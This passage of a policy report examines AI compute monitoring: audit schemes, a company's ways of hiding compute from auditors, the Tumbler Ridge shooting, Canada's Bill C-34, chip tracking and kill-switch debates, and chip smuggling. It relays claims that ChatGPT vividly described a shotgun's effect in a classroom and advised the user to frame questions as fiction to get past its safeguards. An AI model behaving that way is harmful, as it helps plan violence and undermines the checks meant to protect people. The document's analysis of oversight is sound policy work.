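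The company would publish the share of its compute in each category, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify the figures. The report would list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and give an estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the category of research that doesn't improve capabilities. These would be chosen at random, with higher odds for projects that used more compute.

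If a tenth of the compute in that category went into improving capabilities, the chance that all 30 picks would miss it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Cankaya's audits use the same principle and have the same weakness. A misclassified project would very likely appear in the report, but someone would still have to recognise it from the description.

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that extra audit measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. That figure comes from reasoning about possible attacks, so it deserves less confidence than a measured error rate. If it means 6% of the company's total compute, a company allowed to use 20% for capabilities research could use 26% without being caught, nearly a third more. That might be tolerable in a slowdown, where the aim is to reduce the total, but it leaves plenty of compute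 for one secret project.

A particular concern is that a company might misclassify work or use outside compute that doesn't appear in its log. Cloud companies' billing records would help expose hidden rentals, because the auditor could compare them with the company's log. This would be a good use of the cloud companies' record-keeping role and wouldn't require access to anyone's code. It wouldn't work for chips the company owned or rented from a provider the auditor didn't know about.

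Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California already requires, then move it to financial reports or a new law with larger penalties. Executives might still lie, or be deceived by their own staff, but they would probably check the figures more carefully if they were liable for them.

Cankaya's design for a treaty would also record every workload, but with taps that the company couldn't reprogram. Dean and Larsen rely on the company's own software and an auditor. Their approach is likely to be cheaper and quicker to set up, and it may be good enough for a government dealing with its own companies. But a rival government would have little reason to believe the result if it suspected the company and its auditor of colluding.

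### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

Model companies can see what users ask their chatbots, which a log of GPU-hours doesn't record. A shooting in Canada has started an argument about when those companies should tell the police.

In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. According to a letter to Canadian ministers from OpenAI's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system flagged the account in June 2025 and human reviewers examined it. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its rules but did not refer it to the police, because it saw no sign of "credible and imminent planning".

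Accounts differ on who made that decision. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation found that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities about a user who had described gun violence over several days. Drawing on that investigation, The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* says that management decided against it, while Fortune (2026), which draws on the same investigation, attributes the decision to the employees.

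The difference is now at issue in lawsuits against OpenAI. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports claims that the company's global affairs team, led by a political strategist, overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge in April. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province sued the company in September for failing to notify the authorities.

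OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible, so that they cover a user who may be about to commit violence but hasn't mentioned a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it found it today. She dated the work on the criteria to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, which suggests that the work began before the shooting. She didn't mention any attempt to re-examine accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria.

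The ban did little to stop Van Rootselaar from using ChatGPT, because she had a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but found this account only after her name became public.

It is also unclear how ChatGPT responded to her. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) relays claims by the magazine *Mother Jones* that the chatbot vividly described the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom and advised her to present her questions as fiction to get around its safeguards. If this is true, a police referral would have addressed only part of the failure, because the chatbot shouldn't have given those answers to anyone.

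### Canada's bill

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. The bill would require a chatbot to immediately interrupt a conversation if the user expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or serious violence, and then direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls this almost certainly a direct response to Tumbler Ridge.

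The bill does not require companies to tell the police about dangerous users. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), each company would have to publish its criteria and processes, "if any", for notifying the police when it reasonably suspects a risk of death or serious injury. It would also have to publish statistics on its notifications. The words "if any" seem to let a company comply by stating that it has no such process. GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, notes that a new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police, which might put some pressure on such a company.

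The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill, C-34, but thought it fell short. In September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies equally to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor, told The Canadian Press that existing offences and the duties in C-34 would give police and prosecutors adequate tools.

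The bill is still in committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass, but many of its requirements are still undecided. Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, counts 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to others, 19 to the cabinet and 31 to a commission that doesn't yet exist. DLA Piper says it may take years for all the provisions to come into force.

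### The argument over a duty to report

Parliament could still go further and require companies to report dangerous users. The best argument for this is that OpenAI wrote its own reporting threshold, applied it in private and later decided it had been too strict. A law could set a public threshold for every company. It would also reduce the influence of commercial interests, which matters whether or not the claims about OpenAI's global affairs team are true, because any company might hesitate to tell its customers that it sometimes reports them to the police.

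The main objection is that a chatbot company sees what a user types but usually doesn't know whether the user owns a gun, has threatened someone before or is writing a novel. O'Leary defends the original decision as based on "what we could see at that time". OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so even a tiny rate of mistaken referrals could send the police to many innocent people's homes.

This is a good reason not to let software make referrals alone, but a weaker reason for the company to keep its suspicions to itself, because the police can often find the missing context. They may be able to check for a gun licence or earlier complaints, which OpenAI's reviewers can't do. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the police would have had eight months to investigate, though nobody can know whether they would have prevented the shooting.

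Another objection, from an Epoch Times article republished by a Canadian civil liberties group, is that the bill's unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies into policing their users. Chinese platforms have reacted to vague liability by deleting too much. A reporting law that punished only missed threats would similarly lead companies to report too much, and an unnecessary police visit does more harm than a deleted post. The statistics that C-34 requires would help people notice a sudden rise in referrals, but they would be more useful if they showed how many referrals were justified.

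A narrow duty to report would avoid some of these problems. For example, it might apply only when human reviewers have banned an account over a threat of serious violence. The company has already read the messages by then, so reporting them intrudes less than searching everyone's conversations. OpenAI would probably have had to report Van Rootselaar under such a rule. But a company could avoid the duty by reviewing fewer accounts, so the law might also need to set a minimum standard for review. That standard would bring the law closer to compulsory surveillance, and in Canada it would invite a challenge under the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

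### Disclosure and audit laws already in force

Several governments already require AI developers to disclose information, though more about the safety of their models than about individual users. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes two of the American state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will also have to publish safety frameworks, and they must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

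These incidents mainly involve failures of a model or its security, such as loss of control or theft. A user's violent messages would normally fall outside both laws, so neither would have required OpenAI to call the Canadian police.

Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any state. The law is the closest existing one to what Dean and Larsen want, although an annual audit of safety practices is much less demanding than a fortnightly account of every GPU-hour.

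The European Union has gone further than the states. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including its source code, so it can test the model itself instead of relying on the company's description.

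None of these laws gives a government live access, and neither would Canada's bill. The EU comes closest, but the Commission has to request access for a particular evaluation and has no permanent connection to watch a model's users or a company's training runs. In the American states, the company writes the report and is the first to judge whether an incident is serious enough to include.

The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These steps implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) as a set of voluntary commitments signed with Trump on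 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January. Until then, each company can largely decide what its auditor will examine. A company could also withdraw from the accord without breaking the law.

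## The case against mandated access

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all regulate AI developers without live access to their computers, and opponents of mandated access want that to continue. They argue that compulsory access is unlawful, that it is insecure, and that officials will abuse it. They often make these arguments without separating them, but each could be right even if the others are wrong. A court could approve a monitoring system that hackers later break into, and an official might use even a secure system to find out what a political opponent was working on.

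### When monitoring reaches encrypted data

Lisa Lu (2025), of Stanford Law School's class of 2025, sets out the legal argument in detail in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. She objects to rules that a cloud company could follow only by reading its customers' encrypted data, but not to all monitoring.

Her main example is the Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024. Cloud companies would have had to report a foreign customer's training run if the model might help with malicious activity online, such as overloading websites or spreading misinformation. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment and internet addresses, which cloud companies already have. But the department didn't explain how to determine what a model could do.

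A cloud company can report the size of a training run from its billing records. But those records don't show whether the customer is training a translation model or one that finds flaws in software. If the law requires that information, someone may have to look at the training data or the model.

The largest cloud companies have deliberately made it difficult for themselves to inspect their customers' work. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption that can keep a customer's stored data unreadable to the company. They also offer confidential computing, which processes data in an isolated part of the hardware that the company's staff can't see into. To inspect the work of a customer who used both, a cloud company would have to build a new way in. Lu argues that at this point the debate over compute monitoring becomes the old dispute about encryption backdoors.

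### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't restrict private companies, so Lu first asks whether a cloud company that checked its customers would be acting for the government.

Courts have considered a similar question about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online services to report the images they find but doesn't require them to look. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google had not become a government agent by scanning customers' files, because no law compelled the scan. Another court accepted statements from Facebook and Microsoft that they had their own business reasons for searching.

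Lu thinks the 2024 draft rule would not have turned cloud companies into government agents, because it covered only training runs they already knew about. A law that required them to look for others would be different, because there is no public sign that they inspect customers' models now, and they would struggle to argue that they had started for their own reasons. A rule limited to what companies already know is legally safer, but a company that encrypts everything will have very little to report.

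If monitoring software flags a training run and no employee examines it, officials who then open the data may learn more than the company did, so they may need a warrant. Two appeals courts have taken this view of automatically flagged images, and two have disagreed.

Lu then asks whether customers can reasonably expect privacy. She compares encryption to the lock on a briefcase. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in code or in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment had never protected. Lu replies that nobody can work out a modern encryption key the way they might translate a letter. She adds that the Supreme Court has since become more protective of digital data, including the contents and location records of mobile phones. No court has yet decided how these protections apply to encrypted data in the cloud.

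The Constitution gives much less protection to information that people hand over to a business. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that it doesn't protect the list of numbers someone dials, which the phone company records for its own purposes. Lu likens payment details and hours of chip use to dialled numbers, and encrypted training data to what is said on the call. She also doubts that customers give up their rights by accepting a cloud company's terms of service. Courts disagree on the general question, but none of the three companies' terms say the company will monitor customers' content for the police.

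The distinction between usage records and content is the strongest part of Lu's argument, because courts have relied on it for decades. But the Fourth Amendment prohibits only unreasonable searches, so officials with a warrant could still examine a particular customer's data. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the amendment doesn't cover a search of a non-resident foreigner's property abroad. Foreign customers, the only ones the 2024 rule covered, might therefore have a weaker claim than American ones.

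### The First Amendment

The First Amendment protects people and companies from compelled speech as well as censorship. Courts still let the government require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, as long as this isn't too burdensome. A requirement that cloud companies report how many chips a customer rented should easily pass this test. A requirement that they give an opinion on whether a model could help hackers might not, because they would be guessing about something they couldn't see.

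Lu's more ambitious claim is that a law can't make a cloud company write decryption tools. Her closest precedent is from 2016, when a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get past the security on a gunman's iPhone. Apple challenged the order, but the FBI found another way into the phone before the courts settled the question.

The argument depends on treating computer code as speech. Lu says encryption expresses a cloud company's commitment to privacy, so a law requiring the company to undermine its encryption would force it to express the opposite view. The government would then have to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu thinks a general backdoor would fail this test, because it would expose every customer's data to find a few dangerous models. Someone with bad intentions could also get around the backdoor by dividing up a training run or adding another layer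 of encryption.

Her compelled-speech argument is weaker than her privacy argument. The two appeals court decisions she relies on concerned academics who wanted to share encryption code, and one court later withdrew its decision. Many courts also distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function. If every compelled change to software counted as compelled speech, ordinary safety rules for car and aircraft software would also be in doubt, and judges would probably try to avoid that.

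### The monitoring Lu would accept

Lu would limit reports to facts that cloud companies already record, such as customers' identities and how much computing they used. She would also limit which companies the rules cover. Most of what Heim and colleagues propose for cloud companies would fit within these limits, since they don't expect the companies to read customers' code or training data.

She also supports technology that could show a regulator only whether a customer was complying. For example, firmware (the basic software built into a device) could measure how much computing a chip had done and where, so the cloud company wouldn't need to look at the data.

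Lu admits that narrower monitoring may be less useful, because the facts that are easiest to collect lawfully, such as chip-hours, may reveal little about how dangerous a model is. Her argument is therefore compatible with a register of large training runs, but with very little routine inspection of their contents.

### The H20 summons

Lu's idea of reporting from the chip itself would alarm opponents who care more about hardware than about cloud records, including, in the summer of 2025, the Chinese government.

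On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a less advanced AI chip designed to comply with American export limits. According to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025), the regulator said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking and remotely disabling its chips. It also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) adds that Nvidia had to submit supporting evidence under Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

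The Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales to China only about two weeks earlier. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that by 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the chip. The warnings were strongest for work involving the government or national security.

This is weak evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. A company can know how to build a tracking system without having hidden one in a particular chip. Chinese officials may also have wanted to help domestic chipmakers or gain an advantage in trade talks. But the Chip Security Act gave them a plausible reason for suspicion even before the bill had made any progress in Congress.

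The same regulator registers China's chatbots and has paid for a system to test whether platforms censor enough, so it objects to monitoring that a foreign government might control, not to monitoring in general. The United States has similarly restricted the Chinese company Huawei's equipment in American phone networks because it fears Chinese spying. A government that requires access at home may be especially quick to suspect that imported equipment gives another government the same access, because it knows how useful that access is.

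Distrust of Washington is a problem for American plans to track exported chips because it gives buyers a reason to look for another supplier. It is less of a problem for the kind of treaty Cankaya has in mind, where each side would use its own computers and inspect any shared parts.

### Nvidia's security argument

Within a week of the summons, Nvidia published a longer answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the author as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official. Reber addresses both American policymakers who want a way to disable chips remotely and people who suspect that one already exists.

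Reber argues that a built-in control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Good security uses several layers of protection so that one flaw can't bring down a whole system, while a kill switch deliberately creates a single point of failure. He lists hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that use Nvidia's processors. When researchers found the serious processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, governments and companies worked together to remove them, and Reber thinks it would be perverse to add a new flaw by law.

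His historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving itself a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the design, and the government abandoned the programme after a backlash. The example shows that a government can get such a design badly wrong and that customers may refuse to trust it. The chip was never widely used, so the example can't show how often criminals or foreign spies would have broken in.

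Nvidia had a commercial reason to publish the statement, since it hoped to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. An off switch that works on every exported chip would be extremely valuable to a hostile government, however carefully its designers protected it.

Reber makes an exception for optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's "find my phone" feature. Nvidia has since stretched this exception. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the company's tracking tool is open source, so customers can examine how it works. But Nvidia plans to require some foreign cloud companies to run the tool in order to buy its chips, which would leave them little choice.

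The industry's public position has also become harder to defend. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Nvidia's representatives have privately told Representative Bill Foster the opposite, though never in writing. Nvidia still has a strong case against remote off switches, but its conduct undermines any broader objection to checking where chips are.

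### Does the Chip Security Act rule out kill switches?

Supporters of the Act say that Nvidia is attacking something they don't want either. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that the software for answering pings would run separately from a chip's workloads and couldn't read a customer's data, and that a chip someone had moved would keep working normally. The fund also rejects the comparison with the Clipper Chip because pings, unlike the Clipper Chip, wouldn't need new hardware or let the government read private messages.

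This is a convincing defence of pings. Whether it is an adequate defence of the bill depends on what else officials could require, and the wording gives them some discretion. The version that Representative Bill Huizenga proposed for the annual defence bill in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), shows the difficulties, though Congress may vote on a different one.

Nothing in Huizenga's version "may be construed to direct the Secretary to require" a kill switch. The Commerce Secretary clearly doesn't have to require one, but it is less clear that the text prevents the Secretary from choosing to. A separate clause rules out compulsory changes to hardware, but only for location checks.

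The Secretary would also have to study possible improvements within two years, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, and could then make some of them compulsory. A chip that stops working for an unauthorised user has something close to a kill switch. A court might decide that the earlier clause forbids this, and the Secretary would have to give priority to reducing security risks. But Huizenga's version doesn't explicitly ban remote shutdown, which Congress could do in one sentence to remove the doubt.

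The fund also says that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of a problem. Huizenga's version would give the government much more access, letting the Secretary check the ownership and location of exported chips directly and keep a record of where each one was and who was using it. Anyone involved in designing, selling or guarding the chips might have to supply information for this record. The requirements wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States, so they would mostly not affect American users.

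The bill's supporters have therefore answered the claim that location checks must create a backdoor, but not the concern about what a later Secretary might add. With the Act close to passing, Congress has little time to tighten the wording.

### Which objection applies to which measure

An unlawful rule, an insecure system and an abusive official need different remedies. Congress can narrow an unlawful rule or require officials to get a warrant. Engineers can make a system harder to break into, but that won't stop an official who has a valid password. To prevent abuse, someone outside the agency has to be able to see how officials use their access and punish misuse.

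The objections also have different force against different measures. These are rough judgements, and the column on legality concerns only American law.

| Measure | Is it unlawful? | What could an intruder gain? | How could an official abuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of customers and chip-hours | Probably not | Customer lists and the size of projects | Single out companies for political reasons |
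| Pings to exported chips | Probably not | Approximate locations of chips | Build a register for other purposes |
| Access to encrypted workloads | Quite possibly | Models, code and private data | Spy on competitors or critics |
| Remote off switch | Unclear | Power to shut down data centres | Threaten a company or another country |

Reporting from the chip would protect customers' privacy better than letting a cloud company read their data, but it would also add software that an intruder could attack. Legality is also a poor guide to whether monitoring is wise. Chinese data centres that hand over access logs within two hours are obeying Chinese law, but their compliance does not protect the people whose access was logged.

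### Relying on resilience instead

Some researchers emphasise preparing society for AI more than controlling it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

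Resilience means being able to withstand harm and recover from it. For instance, hospitals with good backups could keep working during a cyberattack, and software companies could fix flaws before attackers used them. These measures don't require access to anyone's chips. They also help against models that monitoring would miss, such as those running on smuggled hardware or in a country that refused to sign a treaty.

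People who accept this general argument about priorities could still disagree about monitoring compute. Institutions need some information about AI to prepare for it, which is a reason to support basic reporting. Resilience also takes time to build. If a new model could find thousands of serious software flaws in a week, a hospital that needed a year to replace its old computers would benefit a lot from advance warning.

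## Whether AI compute has few enough places to watch

A government can monitor AI compute only if most of it is in a manageable number of places. China's border filter has few places to watch because two providers control more than 90% of the country's international paths. AI compute is also concentrated, but chipmaking and the training of leading models are much more concentrated than the running of existing models.

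### Who makes and owns the chips

Few companies design AI chips. To work out who owns the world's compute, Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, tracks the chips of five designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Manufacturing is even more concentrated, since all of these except Huawei rely mainly on TSMC in Taiwan to make their leading chips. A government would therefore have to deal with only a handful of companies to get a security mechanism into most new AI chips outside China.

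Ownership is less concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's data miss some owners, so these shares are approximate.

It would take more than five owners to cover 90% of AI compute, against two providers for China's international paths, so AI compute has no chokepoint as narrow as China's. But it is far more concentrated than the American internet, where the top network covers only about 10% of paths. Google alone holds around 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

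About three-quarters of Google's compute comes from TPUs, chips it designs itself. Those TPUs account for roughly 19% of the compute sold worldwide. A tracking tool that works only on Nvidia's chips would miss all of them, so a chip rule would have to cover every major designer.

Location matters as well as ownership, because a government can most easily inspect buildings on its own territory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Most of the largest sites are also in the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) points out that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together seem to have less computing power than one cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana, used by Amazon and Anthropic. American law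 could therefore reach most of the world's AI compute without a treaty.

A monitoring rule that held up construction for a year could drive new data centres out of the regulator's reach. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime and drop the United States to fifth in their ranking of places to build, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A rule that let companies install the monitoring equipment after opening would carry much less of this risk.

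### Why training is easier to watch than use

Training a leading model takes a large cluster, and one with 100,000 recent chips needs well over 100 megawatts of electricity. The cluster's owner has to negotiate with a power company, get permits and put up large buildings, so it would struggle to hide the site from its own government.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, the model occupies 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 could hold the model, and three standard servers with eight chips each would leave some room for the calculations. These servers would be slow by commercial standards but would fit in one or two cupboard-sized racks. At 24 chips per copy,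 100,000 H100s could run more than 4,000 copies.

Epoch AI thinks the leading laboratories probably use less than half of the world's compute, although their share could grow a lot within a few years. A regulator that watched only those laboratories would cover most frontier training but miss most of the chips that could run a finished model.

The number of places to watch depends on the rule. A limit on the largest training runs might require inspectors at a few dozen sites. A ban on using AI to write malicious software would apply to anyone with a few servers.

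### Estimates of smuggling to China

A chokepoint is less useful if smugglers can get chips past it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their top speeds on 8-bit calculations.) The middle estimate is about a third of China's AI compute, but only 3% of the world's.

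Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It first collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that about 157,000 chips were missing or diverted. Two cases account for most of these chips. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware, or about 80,000 chips. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

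Epoch AI reduced these numbers to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China. It then scaled them up to include undetected smuggling, assuming investigators have found between 10% and 80% of the total, with a middle value of 25%. It chose these rates partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If the known cases brought 150,000 H100-equivalents into China and investigators detected 80% of all smuggling, the total would be about 190,000. At a detection rate of 25% it would be 600,000, and at 10% it would be 1.5 million.

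The other method starts from the Chinese sellers. Journalists had found dozens of them, so Epoch AI assumed that there were between 38 and 150 in 2024 and that most sold between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It added a share for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This method gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the known cases. Epoch AI then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the one from known cases.

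Two earlier estimates were somewhat lower. One is from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, and the other from ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology. The table counts actual chips, not H100-equivalents, and gives 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) |
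| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for counting sellers. Part of the CNAS evidence was a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for banned chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but sellers can easily advertise chips they don't have, and CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

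Trade records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the average price in the Supermicro case, about $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is very large for one product on one route.

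Smuggling on this scale is a serious failure of export controls. It matters less for a treaty, because the chips are beyond the American government's reach but not necessarily the Chinese government's. Selling them is legal inside China, so their owners have little reason to hide them from the Chinese government. The chips would evade a treaty's inspectors only if that government helped to conceal them or didn't know where they were.

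### China's own chips

American export rules can't restrict chips that China designs and makes itself. So far, China has not used these chips to build a cluster with close to the computing capacity of the largest American ones. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, as the world's largest for AI. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

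Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to leap ahead soon because export controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to produce chips in large numbers, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

The government wants to change this. China's plan for the communications industry from 2026 to 2030 calls for clusters of 100,000 chips or more and greater use of domestic chips. Its target is to raise the country's AI compute from 1,590 to 9,800 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second), a sixfold increase in five years. Worldwide, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year, or about sixfold in two years, so China could meet its target and still fall further behind.

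A country needs only one sufficiently large cluster to train a dangerous model, so China's clusters could still be dangerous with a smaller share of the world's compute. But bigger clusters would be easier for inspectors to find. The plan also calls for automated monitoring of computing facilities, to match supply with demand and use the chips more efficiently. If the monitoring works, Beijing will have a much better count of its compute, which it could share under a treaty or keep to itself.

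### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download it and run it on a computer of their choice. Monitoring at the model provider can't catch this use, because the developer never sees the requests. The developer also can't take back downloaded copies, and a skilled user can retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests.

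Other ways of monitoring would still work to some extent. A cloud company would have billing records for a user who rented chips, and a location check on the chips would work as before. None of these measures would cover someone who owned three servers and had no tracking on the chips.

Open-weight models are already widespread. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a Chinese industry bulletin, quotes a spokesman for China's economic planning agency as saying that people around the world have downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times. Many of those downloads must be repeats or automated, so there are far fewer users, but no government could track down all the copies.

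This might not matter much if open models were years behind the best closed ones, but *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the gap at 2 to 3.5 months in mid-2026, down from nearly 10 months around the end of 2024. It uses scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to work out how many months earlier a closed model reached each leading open model's level. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.

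These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work. All these comparisons also leave out the stronger models that laboratories keep for internal use.

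Even a model several months behind can do damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A job that small would be hard to notice in a cloud company's billing records.

Monitoring at the model provider therefore gives a government a head start of a few months, perhaps most of a year, before similar abilities are available to everyone. Software companies could use that time to fix flaws. To stop a dangerous open model from spreading at all, a regulator would have to act before its release, while the developer still needed a large cluster to train it.

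### One cluster compared with China's border

The amount of data passing through each place also matters. *The 52nd Statistical Report on China's Internet Development* (2023), from China's internet registry, CNNIC, puts the country's international bandwidth at about 18.5 terabits (trillion bits) a second in December 2022. This is the latest published figure. The series in CEIC's *China Internet*, a commercial database, ends on the same date, and the registry's February 2026 report, *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告*, omits bandwidth from its list of basic internet resources.

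A single AI cluster can move far more data internally. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, each with a network port that can send 400 gigabits a second:

100,000 × 400 gigabits per second = 40,000 terabits per second

| Network | Capacity (terabits per second) | How many times larger the cluster is |
|---|---|---|
| China's international internet, 2022 | 18.5 | 2,200 |
| The same, if it grew as fast from 2022 to 2026 as from 2018 to 2022 | 46 | 860 |
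| All international internet links, 2026 | 2,259 | 18 |

The world total comes from Brodsky (2026), in *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps*.

China's published figure is well below what its cables could carry. CAICT's *Report on China's Participation in the Construction and Protection of International Communication* (2025) gives a designed capacity of 192 terabits a second for PEACE, a submarine cable in which Chinese companies have invested. By the end of 2024, Chinese companies had invested in 17 working international cables, some of which don't land in China. If all 17 matched PEACE's capacity and served only China, they could carry about 3,300 terabits a second, and the cluster could still move 12 times as much.

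The cluster's figure is also a maximum, because the ports are partly idle while the chips calculate. Even at a tenth of full capacity, the chips would send more than 200 times as much data as China's international links could carry in 2022.

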